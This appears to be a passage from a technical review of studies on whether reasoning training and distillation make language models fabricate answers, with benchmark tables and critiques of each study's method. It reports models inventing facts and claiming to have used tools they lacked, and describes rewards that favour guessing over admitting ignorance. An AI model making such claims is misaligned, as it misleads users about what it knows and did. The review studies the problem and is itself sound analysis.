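If abstaining also loses 3 points, guessing is never worse than abstaining, and the models in this experiment guessed on unfamiliar questions. If abstaining scores 0, it is better than guessing whenever $p$ is below 60%, and the models increasingly abstained. In the 100-question example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of −2.5, so scoring abstentions at 0 would teach the student to abstain on all 60 questions.

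Goldberg points out that if a model never writes "I don't know", the reward has nothing to reinforce. He suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstention, but warns that the model may then learn to decline too often. In the example, this would mean the student refusing some of the 40 questions it can answer.

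## How reasoning training can raise fabrication

The teacher of a distilled reasoning model has usually gone through reasoning training, which may have made it more willing to guess. If so, a student could learn to fabricate from its teacher, and closer imitation would make the problem worse. Before blaming distillation for a student's fabrications, we need to know how often reasoning models fabricate and how much of that comes from their training.

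### More answers from o3, right and wrong

The best-known figures come from the system card (a report on safety tests) that OpenAI (2025) released in April for two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The card compares them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The table gives percentages, and its "neither" columns are 100 minus the two published rates, assuming both rates are shares of all questions.

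| Model | PersonQA right | PersonQA hallucinated | Neither | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 20 | 79 | 1 |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said o3 makes both more accurate claims and more false ones because it makes more claims overall. It added that finding the cause would take more research.

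The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. Per 100 questions, o3 seems to have answered 29 that o1 did not, adding a net 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. About 75% of o1's answers were right, compared with about 41% of the extra ones, so o3 was probably answering questions on which it was much less sure. Which model does better depends on the scoring. If only right answers count, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. With 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, o1 scores 46 and o3 scores 19.

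These figures can't show what reasoning training does, because OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning. PersonQA is also an internal test, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could find no further details of it. He doubted that the rise from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines.

### Li and Ng's six pairs

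A better design compares reasoning models with similar models that haven't had reasoning training. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six such pairs. They paired DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same company. Each of the other four pairs matched an instruction-tuned model with the R1-distilled model of the same size and family. Three were pairs of Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one was a pair of Llama models with 8 billion.

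The researchers tested the models on three benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, the models wrote answers and a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether they were truthful. HalluQA works the same way, with 450 Chinese questions and GPT-4 as the judge. For HaluEval, the models had to pick the factually correct answer from two candidates for each of 10,000 questions. The researchers report much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models on all three. The table gives the percentage of answers that were truthful or correct for the pairs whose scores they list in full. It also includes GPT-4o and o1, which they tested separately from the six pairs.

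| Without → with reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-distilled Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng try to explain how reinforcement learning causes hallucination, but four of their six model pairs don't test this directly because they use R1-distilled students, which had no reinforcement learning of their own. The students' scores could reflect a fault copied from R1, the effect of fine-tuning mostly on mathematics and code, or both. Li and Ng also don't compare any of the four students with the model it started from. That leaves DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ as evidence about reinforcement learning.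 The result for o1 suggests the opposite effect, though o1 may not have started from GPT-4o.

The HaluEval scores also look wrong. Picking one of two answers at random would give 50%, but the distilled Qwen-7B scored 11.6% and even the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.4%. Either these models prefer false answers, which seems unlikely, or the scoring counted unfinished or badly formatted answers as wrong. If the scoring is the cause, part of the measured rise in hallucination comes from answers that a program couldn't match to the correct one. Small distilled models that write at length would be especially prone to this.

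To find out where the errors come from, Li and Ng read R1's responses to 200 HaluEval questions that it got wrong and DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly. Most often, an incorrect intermediate reasoning step led to a wrong answer. The next most common pattern was sound reasoning followed by an answer that contradicted it. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer but changed it after further reasoning, which Li and Ng call overthinking. The remaining cases included unfinished responses and answers that didn't match the reference.

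This is a useful description of how R1 fails, but it is poor evidence about why, because the sample excludes questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong. The researchers also sampled responses at a temperature of 1, so some answers would differ by chance even if the two models were equally accurate. If two identical models each had a 60% chance of answering every question correctly, the first would be right and the second wrong on 24% of the questions.

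### Rewards that count only right answers

Li and Ng blame the reward. In the usual form of reasoning training, a response earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Their theoretical argument has three parts, and the first concerns the noise in the training signal. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The gradient $g$ from one sampled response is zero with probability $1-p$, because a wrong answer earns nothing, and equals $\nabla\log\pi(y^*|x)$ with probability $p$, where $\pi$ is the model and $y^*$ a correct answer to question $x$. The variance is then

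$$\text{Var}(g) = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla\log\pi(y^*|x)\|^2$$

They state that this is extremely high when $p$ is small. For a gradient of a given size, it is in fact low. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and only 0.0099 at $p=0.01$. What grows is the noise relative to the average signal, a qualification that appears in their proof:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This ratio is 1 at $p=0.5$ and about 10 at $p=0.01$. Their experiments used eight responses per question, and at $p=0.01$ all eight are wrong 92% of the time, so the model usually learns nothing from the question. This explains well why reinforcement learning is slow and unstable on hard questions, but not why the model would start making things up.

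The second part of the argument is that a model must keep its outputs varied to find rare right answers, and that varied outputs include more hallucinations. But training also concentrates probability on answers that earned a reward, which reduces variety. The argument doesn't establish which effect is larger, so training may not make the model's answers more varied overall.

The third part is mathematically sound. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question always earns 0, so its gradient is zero and training never corrects it. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore leave a confident error in place, but this doesn't show that they create one.

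A simpler argument seems stronger. As in Kang and colleagues' experiment on scoring abstentions, a reward that treats "I don't know" like a wrong answer favours guessing. Li and Ng trained their models with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same question. Each response $i$ gets an advantage, which is positive if training should make the response more likely:

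$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question it can only guess at. Five say "I don't know", two are wrong guesses and one is a lucky right guess. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses get −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a false answer. The three guesses, however, have an average advantage of +0.63.

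This argument is weakest for questions unlike those used in training. Reasoning training mostly uses problems that have an answer, and if a model never abstained on mathematics, the reward has no abstentions to discourage. The habit of always answering would have to spread from mathematics to other questions, such as those about people, and only experiments can show whether it does.

Li and Ng's remedy suggests that the reward matters more than reinforcement learning itself. On questions that come with Wikipedia passages, a separate model scores each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the passages support it, 0 if they are neutral and −1 if they contradict it. The method adds the average score to the reward for the final answer, so a response with a right answer and ten sentences, six supported, two neutral and two contradicted, earns $1 + 4/10 = 1.4$. It also reverses the advantage for tokens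 in false sentences of good responses and in true sentences of bad ones.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 such questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 39.5% to 52.0% on HalluQA, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on grade-school mathematics problems. The rise on HaluEval, from 48.0% to 83.0%, is probably less meaningful, because training may have taught the model to put its answers in the expected format.

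### Invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model invented tools as it went through reinforcement learning. They chose 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark and, for each one, had ChatGPT write requests that only that tool could fulfil. They then withheld the tool. In one task, the user names a tool but the model has none, and in the other, the model has an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should admit that the tool is missing. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

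The researchers trained this model with GRPO on synthetic tasks that require tool calls, once with the usual written reasoning before each action and once without it. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each model hallucinated and its average reward on held-out training tasks.

| Model | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
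| After training without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| After training with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step itself is most closely associated with the increase in hallucination. The effect is very large, but the model trained with reasoning also gained more reward than the one trained without it (0.23 versus 0.06), so some of the gap may come from more effective training of any kind. Every training task also came with the tools needed to solve it, so the model was never rewarded for pointing out that a tool was missing, which is the situation the argument about rewards describes.

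In another run, the team trained the model only on grade-school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, yet its hallucination rates on both tool tasks rose steadily. This is the best evidence here that a habit of answering can spread from mathematics to unrelated requests. General damage to the model seems an unlikely explanation, at least for the run on tool tasks, where its score on a standard instruction-following test slipped only from 62.4 to 59.8 and its score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

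Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. After the mathematics training, its activations had changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, which they took as a sign that training had disrupted how the model handles tools. But after training on tool tasks, the activations had changed by similar amounts on both kinds of input. A classifier reading the activations could tell correct from hallucinated responses about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they don't have a complete causal account.

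Telling the trained model not to use any tool it hadn't been given lowered the first rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training on pairs of responses, with honest admissions preferred to invented tools and correct tool calls preferred to needless refusals, lowered it to 55.8%. That was still well above the original model's 34.8%, and the reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

They also tested models that other developers had trained, including R1 and two of its students.

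| Without → with reasoning | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-distilled Llama-8B | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |

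Yin and colleagues take the results for the distilled models as a sign that the tendency to hallucinate transfers through distillation. But the R1-distilled Qwen-7B invented tools on 74.3% of requests, and R1 on only 17.6%. Inheritance alone can't explain this, because a student that copied its teacher's behaviour on these requests would have invented tools far less often. Small size must also contribute, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented tools on 34.8% of requests without any teacher. The starting model may contribute too, but nobody measured how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B invents tools. The model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 90.2%, worse than the distilled one, so a 7-billion-parameter model can acquire this fault without imitating another model.

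### Invented terms

Newer results are more mixed. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 nonexistent terms by recombining parts of real names and terms. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any combination that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers totaling over 2.3 trillion tokens. The benchmark counts any information a model gives about one of the remaining terms as a hallucination, although a few of the terms may exist outside the collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the tested model abstained in each response.

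The table gives hallucination rates in percent on about 1,000 invented terms. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI reasoning model with an adjustable level of reasoning.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
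| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |

The reasoning models fabricated more often than most of the others. Jung and Gonen note that this agrees with earlier work, including Yao and colleagues' comparison of training pipelines and Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning fine-tuning makes models abstain less. But Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, did worse than both reasoning models on every type of question, so differences between developers' training can outweigh the effect of reasoning.

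When asked directly whether an invented term existed, the R1-distilled model said yes only 9.4% of the time, yet when asked what such a term meant, it gave an explanation 67% of the time. It evidently had some ability to recognise unfamiliar terms but didn't use it when the question assumed the term was real. Distillation may not be the cause. Jung and Gonen didn't test Qwen2.5-32B, the model that was trained on R1's outputs, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B is a poor substitute because size also affects fabrication. Within the Qwen3 family, for instance, the fabrication rate on questions about an invented term's origin was 3.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 14.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one.

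GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium than at low reasoning on all four types of question and on a set of invented event and place names. But this comparison covers one model at two settings, and the rates count only responses that reached a final answer. At medium and high reasoning, the model often hit the length limit first, and the questions it didn't finish may be the ones where it would have made something up.

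### Turning reasoning off

A developer can also switch reasoning on and off in the same model, which keeps its training and knowledge constant. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, did this in settings where a program has access to the true state: small grid worlds with objects, doors, fire and water; chess positions; and recorded Linux terminal sessions. They count any claim that is false in that world as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates in percent with reasoning off and then on. The reasoning setting was high for the grid and terminal questions and medium for chess.

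| Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds, all | 4.8 → 4.8 | 7.2 → 8.0 |
| Grid worlds, cause and effect | 24.5 → 24.7 | 19.7 → 25.9 |
| Chess, all | 48.3 → 0.3 | 39.7 → 19.8 |
| Terminal, all | 13.6 → 3.4 | 20.8 → 16.1 |
| Terminal, uncertainty | 19.2 → 15.7 | 41.3 → 38.5 |

In the grid worlds, reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.5 and slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's fabrication rate, mainly on questions about what would happen after an action. Liu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate states. Reasoning helped both models on chess and terminal questions, and it removed almost all of GPT-5.5's chess errors. The chess comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for each answer, while reasoning models had another 16,000 for thinking.

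Many of these errors are not fabrications in the ordinary sense. Miscounting the pieces captured over 60 moves, for example, is a calculation mistake, which reasoning unsurprisingly helps prevent. The uncertainty questions come closer to fabrication because they test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence. They were the hardest terminal questions for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at every setting. GPT-5.5's rate on them was 19.2% with reasoning off, then 22.1%, 23.1%, 15.7% and 21.4% as the reasoning level rose. With only about 105 such questions, each percentage point is roughly one question, so the safest reading is that reasoning made little difference.

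The experiment also can't show whether reasoning training causes fabrication, because GPT-5.5 went through that training and would keep any habit of guessing it picked up even with reasoning switched off. Comparing GPT-5.5 with o3 gives some idea of how the problem has changed since the 2025 system card. At medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 5.9% of all the terminal questions and o3 on 10.2%. On the uncertainty questions, both models hallucinated 23.1% of the time.

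## Distilled reasoning models compared with the models they started from

Li and Ng compared R1's students with instruction-tuned models rather than with the models the students started from, as did Yin and colleagues. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the right comparison by testing four of the students against their starting models. It also tested the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which answered more factual questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3. The students, on average, answered fewer correctly than they had before distillation.

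### Three training pipelines

Yao and colleagues took their questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and from the 17,944 questions in TriviaQA's validation set. They left out the Wikipedia excerpts that come with TriviaQA, so the models had to answer from memory. Instead of exact matching, which would reject "Brunei" where the reference answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for the country, they used Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on to judge the answers. Qwen3-32B was also one of the models tested, so it judged some of its own answers.

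The researchers grouped the reasoning models by training method. Some developers fine-tune a model on written reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning, some apply reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and some only fine-tune on reasoning text from a larger model, which is called trace distillation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the comparison model, then for the reasoning model.

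| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
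| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-distilled Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-distilled Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
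| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Yao and colleagues average each distilled model's scores on the two benchmarks. This average fell from 35.2% to 25.6% for the Llama 8B student, from 34.7% to 31.9% for the Qwen 14B student, from 36.9% to 35.2% for the Qwen 32B student, and from 48.0% to 46.0% for the Llama 70B student. It fell only slightly, from 34.2% to 33.8%, for Qwen3-14B, a newer model that they also class as distilled.

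Some students' scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other, which these averages don't show. The 70B student lost 5.0 points on SimpleQA but gained 1.1 on TriviaQA, and Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern with smaller changes. With this many questions, a difference of about a point on either benchmark could be chance. Only the smallest student, Llama 8B, did much worse on both. Its number of correct answers fell by almost half on SimpleQA and by a quarter on TriviaQA.

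The table also contains the four models needed to isolate the effect of a teacher, though Yao and colleagues don't point this out. DAPO-Qwen-32B started from Qwen2.5-32B, like the R1-distilled student, but was trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. It lost 3.8 points on SimpleQA and 5.6 on TriviaQA, whereas the distilled student lost 2.3 and 1.1. For this starting model, reasoning training lowered factual accuracy with or without a teacher, but less with one. This is only one comparison, and the two recipes differ in much besides the teacher, but it is evidence against blaming distillation itself for the loss.

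### Base models, chat models and abstentions

Yao and colleagues could not afford to train models, so they used ones that developers had published. DeepSeek-R1 was trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which was too expensive for them to run, so they used the chat version as its baseline. Two of the other three models that went through both stages also have a chat model as their baseline (for Qwen3-32B, it is the same model with reasoning off). Most of the distilled models have a base model as their baseline, which has had only pretraining. The researchers put the same three example answers in the prompts for base and chat models, but the two kinds of baseline still differ because developers have often taught chat models to decline questions they can't answer.

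In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared two of the same students with the instruction-tuned Qwen models rather than the base models. The R1-distilled Qwen-32B scored 7.3% on SimpleQA, almost the same as the 7.4% Yao and colleagues found. But the instruction-tuned model scored 5.3%, while the base model in Yao and colleagues' study scored 9.7%. The student therefore gained about 2 points in one study and lost about 2 in the other because the comparison models differed.

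The reason is probably abstention. Zeng and colleagues counted the answers on SimpleQA and on FreshQA, another set of factual questions, that made no attempt at an answer:

| Size | Without reasoning training | Distilled | Reasoning model trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | | 81 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B declined about half of the questions, while its distilled relative declined almost none. If the accuracy figures count every question, the distilled model got about 85 more SimpleQA questions right than the instruction-tuned model. Across both benchmarks, it also gave roughly 2,300 more wrong answers. On questions that both kinds of model attempted, Zeng and colleagues found that the smaller reasoning models were generally not notably more accurate.

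A model's accuracy stays the same if it replaces 1,000 abstentions with 1,000 false statements. Yao and colleagues used SimpleQA's grading instructions, which have a separate grade for not attempting an answer, but they published only the share of correct answers. Their results therefore don't show whether a student that lost accuracy was making more things up, and their use of "hallucination" for every failure to answer correctly is too broad.

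DeepSeek started the 14B and 32B Qwen students from base models, which may never have had the habit of declining to answer. Instruction-tuned models acquire it in later training that these students skipped. Zeng and colleagues' counts therefore do not show that distillation removed the habit. The more cautious reading is that DeepSeek's training examples, mostly mathematics and code, did not teach it. The 70B student is the exception, because DeepSeek started it from an instruction-tuned Llama model, although Yao and colleagues label that model "Base". Counting its abstentions before and after distillation would show directly whether the training removed an existing habit.

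### Whether the teacher really improved

R1 also abstained less than V3, so part of its gain could come from guessing. In Zeng and colleagues' figures, R1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 29.7% and V3's was 21.4%, a difference of about 360 questions. R1 declined 399 fewer questions than V3 over both benchmarks. Even if all of these were SimpleQA questions and R1 got 30% of them right, they would account for only about 120 of the 360. The 30% is generous, because V3 presumably declined the harder questions. Most of the gain must therefore come from questions that V3 attempted and got wrong.

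Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found a difference in the same direction on other kinds of recall. When asked for the answer alone, R1 beat V3 by 51.3% to 43.0% on facts about less well-known people and things (PopQA), by 63.8% to 41.5% on the meaning of patent codes, and by 77.8% to 54.1% on the meaning of medical codes. The patent and medical questions are multiple-choice, which leaves little room for abstention to distort the comparison. But there are only 94 patent questions, so the gap there is about 21 answers.

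The benefit to the teacher does not extend to every kind of factual task. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on six benchmarks of long answers. Both made significantly more false claims than their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark, and the share of their claims that were correct was more than ten points lower on average. R1 also gave less detail than V3, so its lower precision did not come with more complete answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found no gain on a small test of short questions either. Colleagues of the evaluation team wrote a little over 100 questions about their own niche interests. R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, answered 73.7% correctly, against 75.0% for the March version of V3, with a spread of about 6 points between runs. These questions were easier than SimpleQA's, which may have left less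 room for reasoning to help.

R1 therefore seems to have improved on short questions about obscure facts, but to have stayed the same or gotten worse on long answers. If distillation had transferred this ability, R1's students should have improved on the short questions.

### Repeating a mistake and contradicting the reasoning

Yao and colleagues blame two behaviours for the losses. In the first, which they call flaw repetition, a model goes round and round the same mistaken thought and may run out of space before it answers. One model, asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear, produced the same wrong line again and again and never gave an answer. The other behaviour is a mismatch between reasoning and answer. The R1-distilled Qwen-32B, asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz group, settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and then answered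 "Fred Hager". (The reference answer in this example is Keppard, which is itself wrong, since Jelly Roll Morton led the group.)

The researchers collected wrong answers from one model of each kind and had Qwen3-32B check them for both faults. The figures are percentages of the wrong answers.

| Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
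| GLM-4-Z1-32B (fine-tuning, then reinforcement) | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement only) | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Mismatches are rare in the distilled model and hardly more common than in GLM-4-Z1-32B, so they can't explain why one kind of model lost accuracy and the other gained it. Repetition could explain more of the loss on TriviaQA. The 14B student got 41.4% of the questions wrong. If repetition made up the same share of its wrong answers as it did for the 7B student, about 7 in every 100 questions would have ended in repetition. If the starting model would have answered those questions correctly at its usual rate of 64%, repetition would account for about 5 of the 5.7 points the student lost. This is an upper limit, because a model probably repeats itself more on questions it would have failed anyway. On SimpleQA,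 where the starting model was right only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives about half a point.

These counts have some problems. Yao and colleagues attribute the distilled model's wrong answers to the 32B student in the text but to the 7B student in the table, and the 7B student doesn't appear in the accuracy results. At least 80% of the distilled model's wrong answers showed neither behaviour. The paper also counts some failures to finish as hallucinations, although a model that runs out of space in the middle of a loop has asserted nothing to the user.

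Errors in the reasoning matter even when the model doesn't repeat them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) sampled 100 reasoning traces per question and used a search-enabled model to check each fact recalled in them. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, traces without a false fact led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with one. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the paper also compared traces for the same question. The gap was smaller but still present, and the regression line relating the two success rates had a slope of 0.84. If that line passes near the origin, a false fact lowers the chance of a correct answer by about a sixth, compared with more than a third in the raw figures.

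Schulman's argument also applies here, since a small student that learns to write out its reasoning as its teacher does is likely to recall more false facts than the teacher.

### Imitating a search for facts

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how a model finds facts it has already learned. To identify a medical code, R1 tends to recall the chapter it belongs to, then the range of codes, then the procedure. When the researchers told V3 to follow the same steps, its accuracy on medical codes rose from 54.1% to 71.7%, so it had already learned many of the answers. Distilled models often did worse than reasoning models on recall, and sometimes worse than base and instruction-tuned models. After reading the outputs, the researchers concluded that the distilled models imitate self-correction without dropping wrong hypotheses.

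They supported this with a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on facts that it had gotten wrong three times in a row and that they never found when searching a large text collection. They tested it on different kinds of facts that occur often in that collection but that it had also gotten wrong three times, so its accuracy started at 0%. The table gives its accuracy on the test set after each type of training.

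| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the supplied answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, collected once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new answers collected for every batch | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers collected once | 3.37% |
| Reinforcement learning, answers refreshed on each pass over the data | 7.69% |
| Reinforcement learning on new answers before every update | 10.1% |

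The recency of the model's own answers mattered. Penalising wrong answers, which is the main thing reinforcement learning adds to fine-tuning on refreshed answers, made no detectable difference. A trace-distilled student trains on a fixed set of another model's answers, which might explain why R1's gains didn't transfer to its students. This would also suggest that on-policy distillation should do better.

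However, none of the six methods used a teacher's reasoning. Fine-tuning on answers alone gives the model no examples of search to copy, while R1's traces contain many. The gains are also small in absolute terms, since even the best method left about 90% of the test facts inaccessible to the model.

Two other models provide a more direct test of whether reinforcement learning restores a distilled student's factual accuracy. DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-32B are R1-distilled Qwen students that other organisations trained further by reinforcement learning, on code and mathematics respectively. Because they have been through both stages, they should have improved under Yao and colleagues' scheme. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, however, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 5.7% to 5.3% for the 14B model and from 7.3% to 6.8% for the 32B model, while accuracy on FreshQA stayed within half a point for both.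 Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics after distillation apparently did not restore factual accuracy, which makes the division into three pipelines less convincing. Perhaps GLM-4-Z1 and R1 improved because of what their developers put in the training data.

For newer students, published comparisons tend to leave out a model needed to isolate the effect of distillation. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, one of the small Qwen3 models that Yao and colleagues describe as distilled, recalls more with reasoning than without: 23.7% against 20.5% on PopQA and 40.0% against 33.8% on medical codes. But these scores all come from the distilled model, so they measure the effect of reasoning while answering. The base model might have scored higher than the distilled model does with or without reasoning. In *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of factual programming knowledge, the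 Qwen3-8B student that DeepSeek distilled from R1-0528 trails its teacher on 18 of 22 scores, but an 8-billion-parameter model would trail one with 671 billion parameters however it was trained.

### Confidence measured by agreement

Yao and colleagues also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each model every question ten times, took the most common answer as the model's answer, and used its share of the ten answers as the confidence. If seven of the ten answers were "Brunei", the confidence was 70%. This method doesn't use token probabilities or the model's stated confidence.

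Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.015, to 0.127, for the R1-distilled Qwen-14B and by 0.073, to 0.183, for Qwen3-14B, each compared with its base model. It fell by 0.026, to 0.120, for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It rose by 0.042, to 0.156, for DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning only.

The increase for R1's student is too small to be strong evidence. The researchers sampled the Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7 and R1's students at 0.6, with different cut-offs for discarding unlikely tokens. These settings change how often ten answers agree, regardless of what a model has learned. Taking the most common of ten answers also inflates confidence. A model that gives two answers equally often would show about 62% confidence on average, when the correct figure is 50%.

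The student's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 5.7 points, while its ECE rose by only 1.5. If it was overconfident both before and after distillation, its answers must have become less consistent, lowering its confidence by most of the drop in accuracy. Qwen3-14B's result is more worrying because it became slightly more accurate but much less calibrated. The researchers did not report calibration for the Llama 8B student, which lost the most accuracy.

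Zeng and colleagues measured stated confidence, and the results depend heavily on the kind of question. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), first for the model without reasoning training, then for the reasoning model.

| Models | AIME | GPQA | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct → R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 0.760 → 0.342 | 0.469 → 0.244 | 0.625 → 0.719 | 0.436 → 0.523 |
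| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.438 → 0.483 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.570 → 0.136 | 0.354 → 0.082 | 0.515 → 0.324 | 0.356 → 0.299 |

The teacher is better calibrated than V3 on all four tests. Its students are better calibrated than the instruction-tuned models on mathematics and science, largely because they get far more of those questions right. They are worse calibrated on factual questions.

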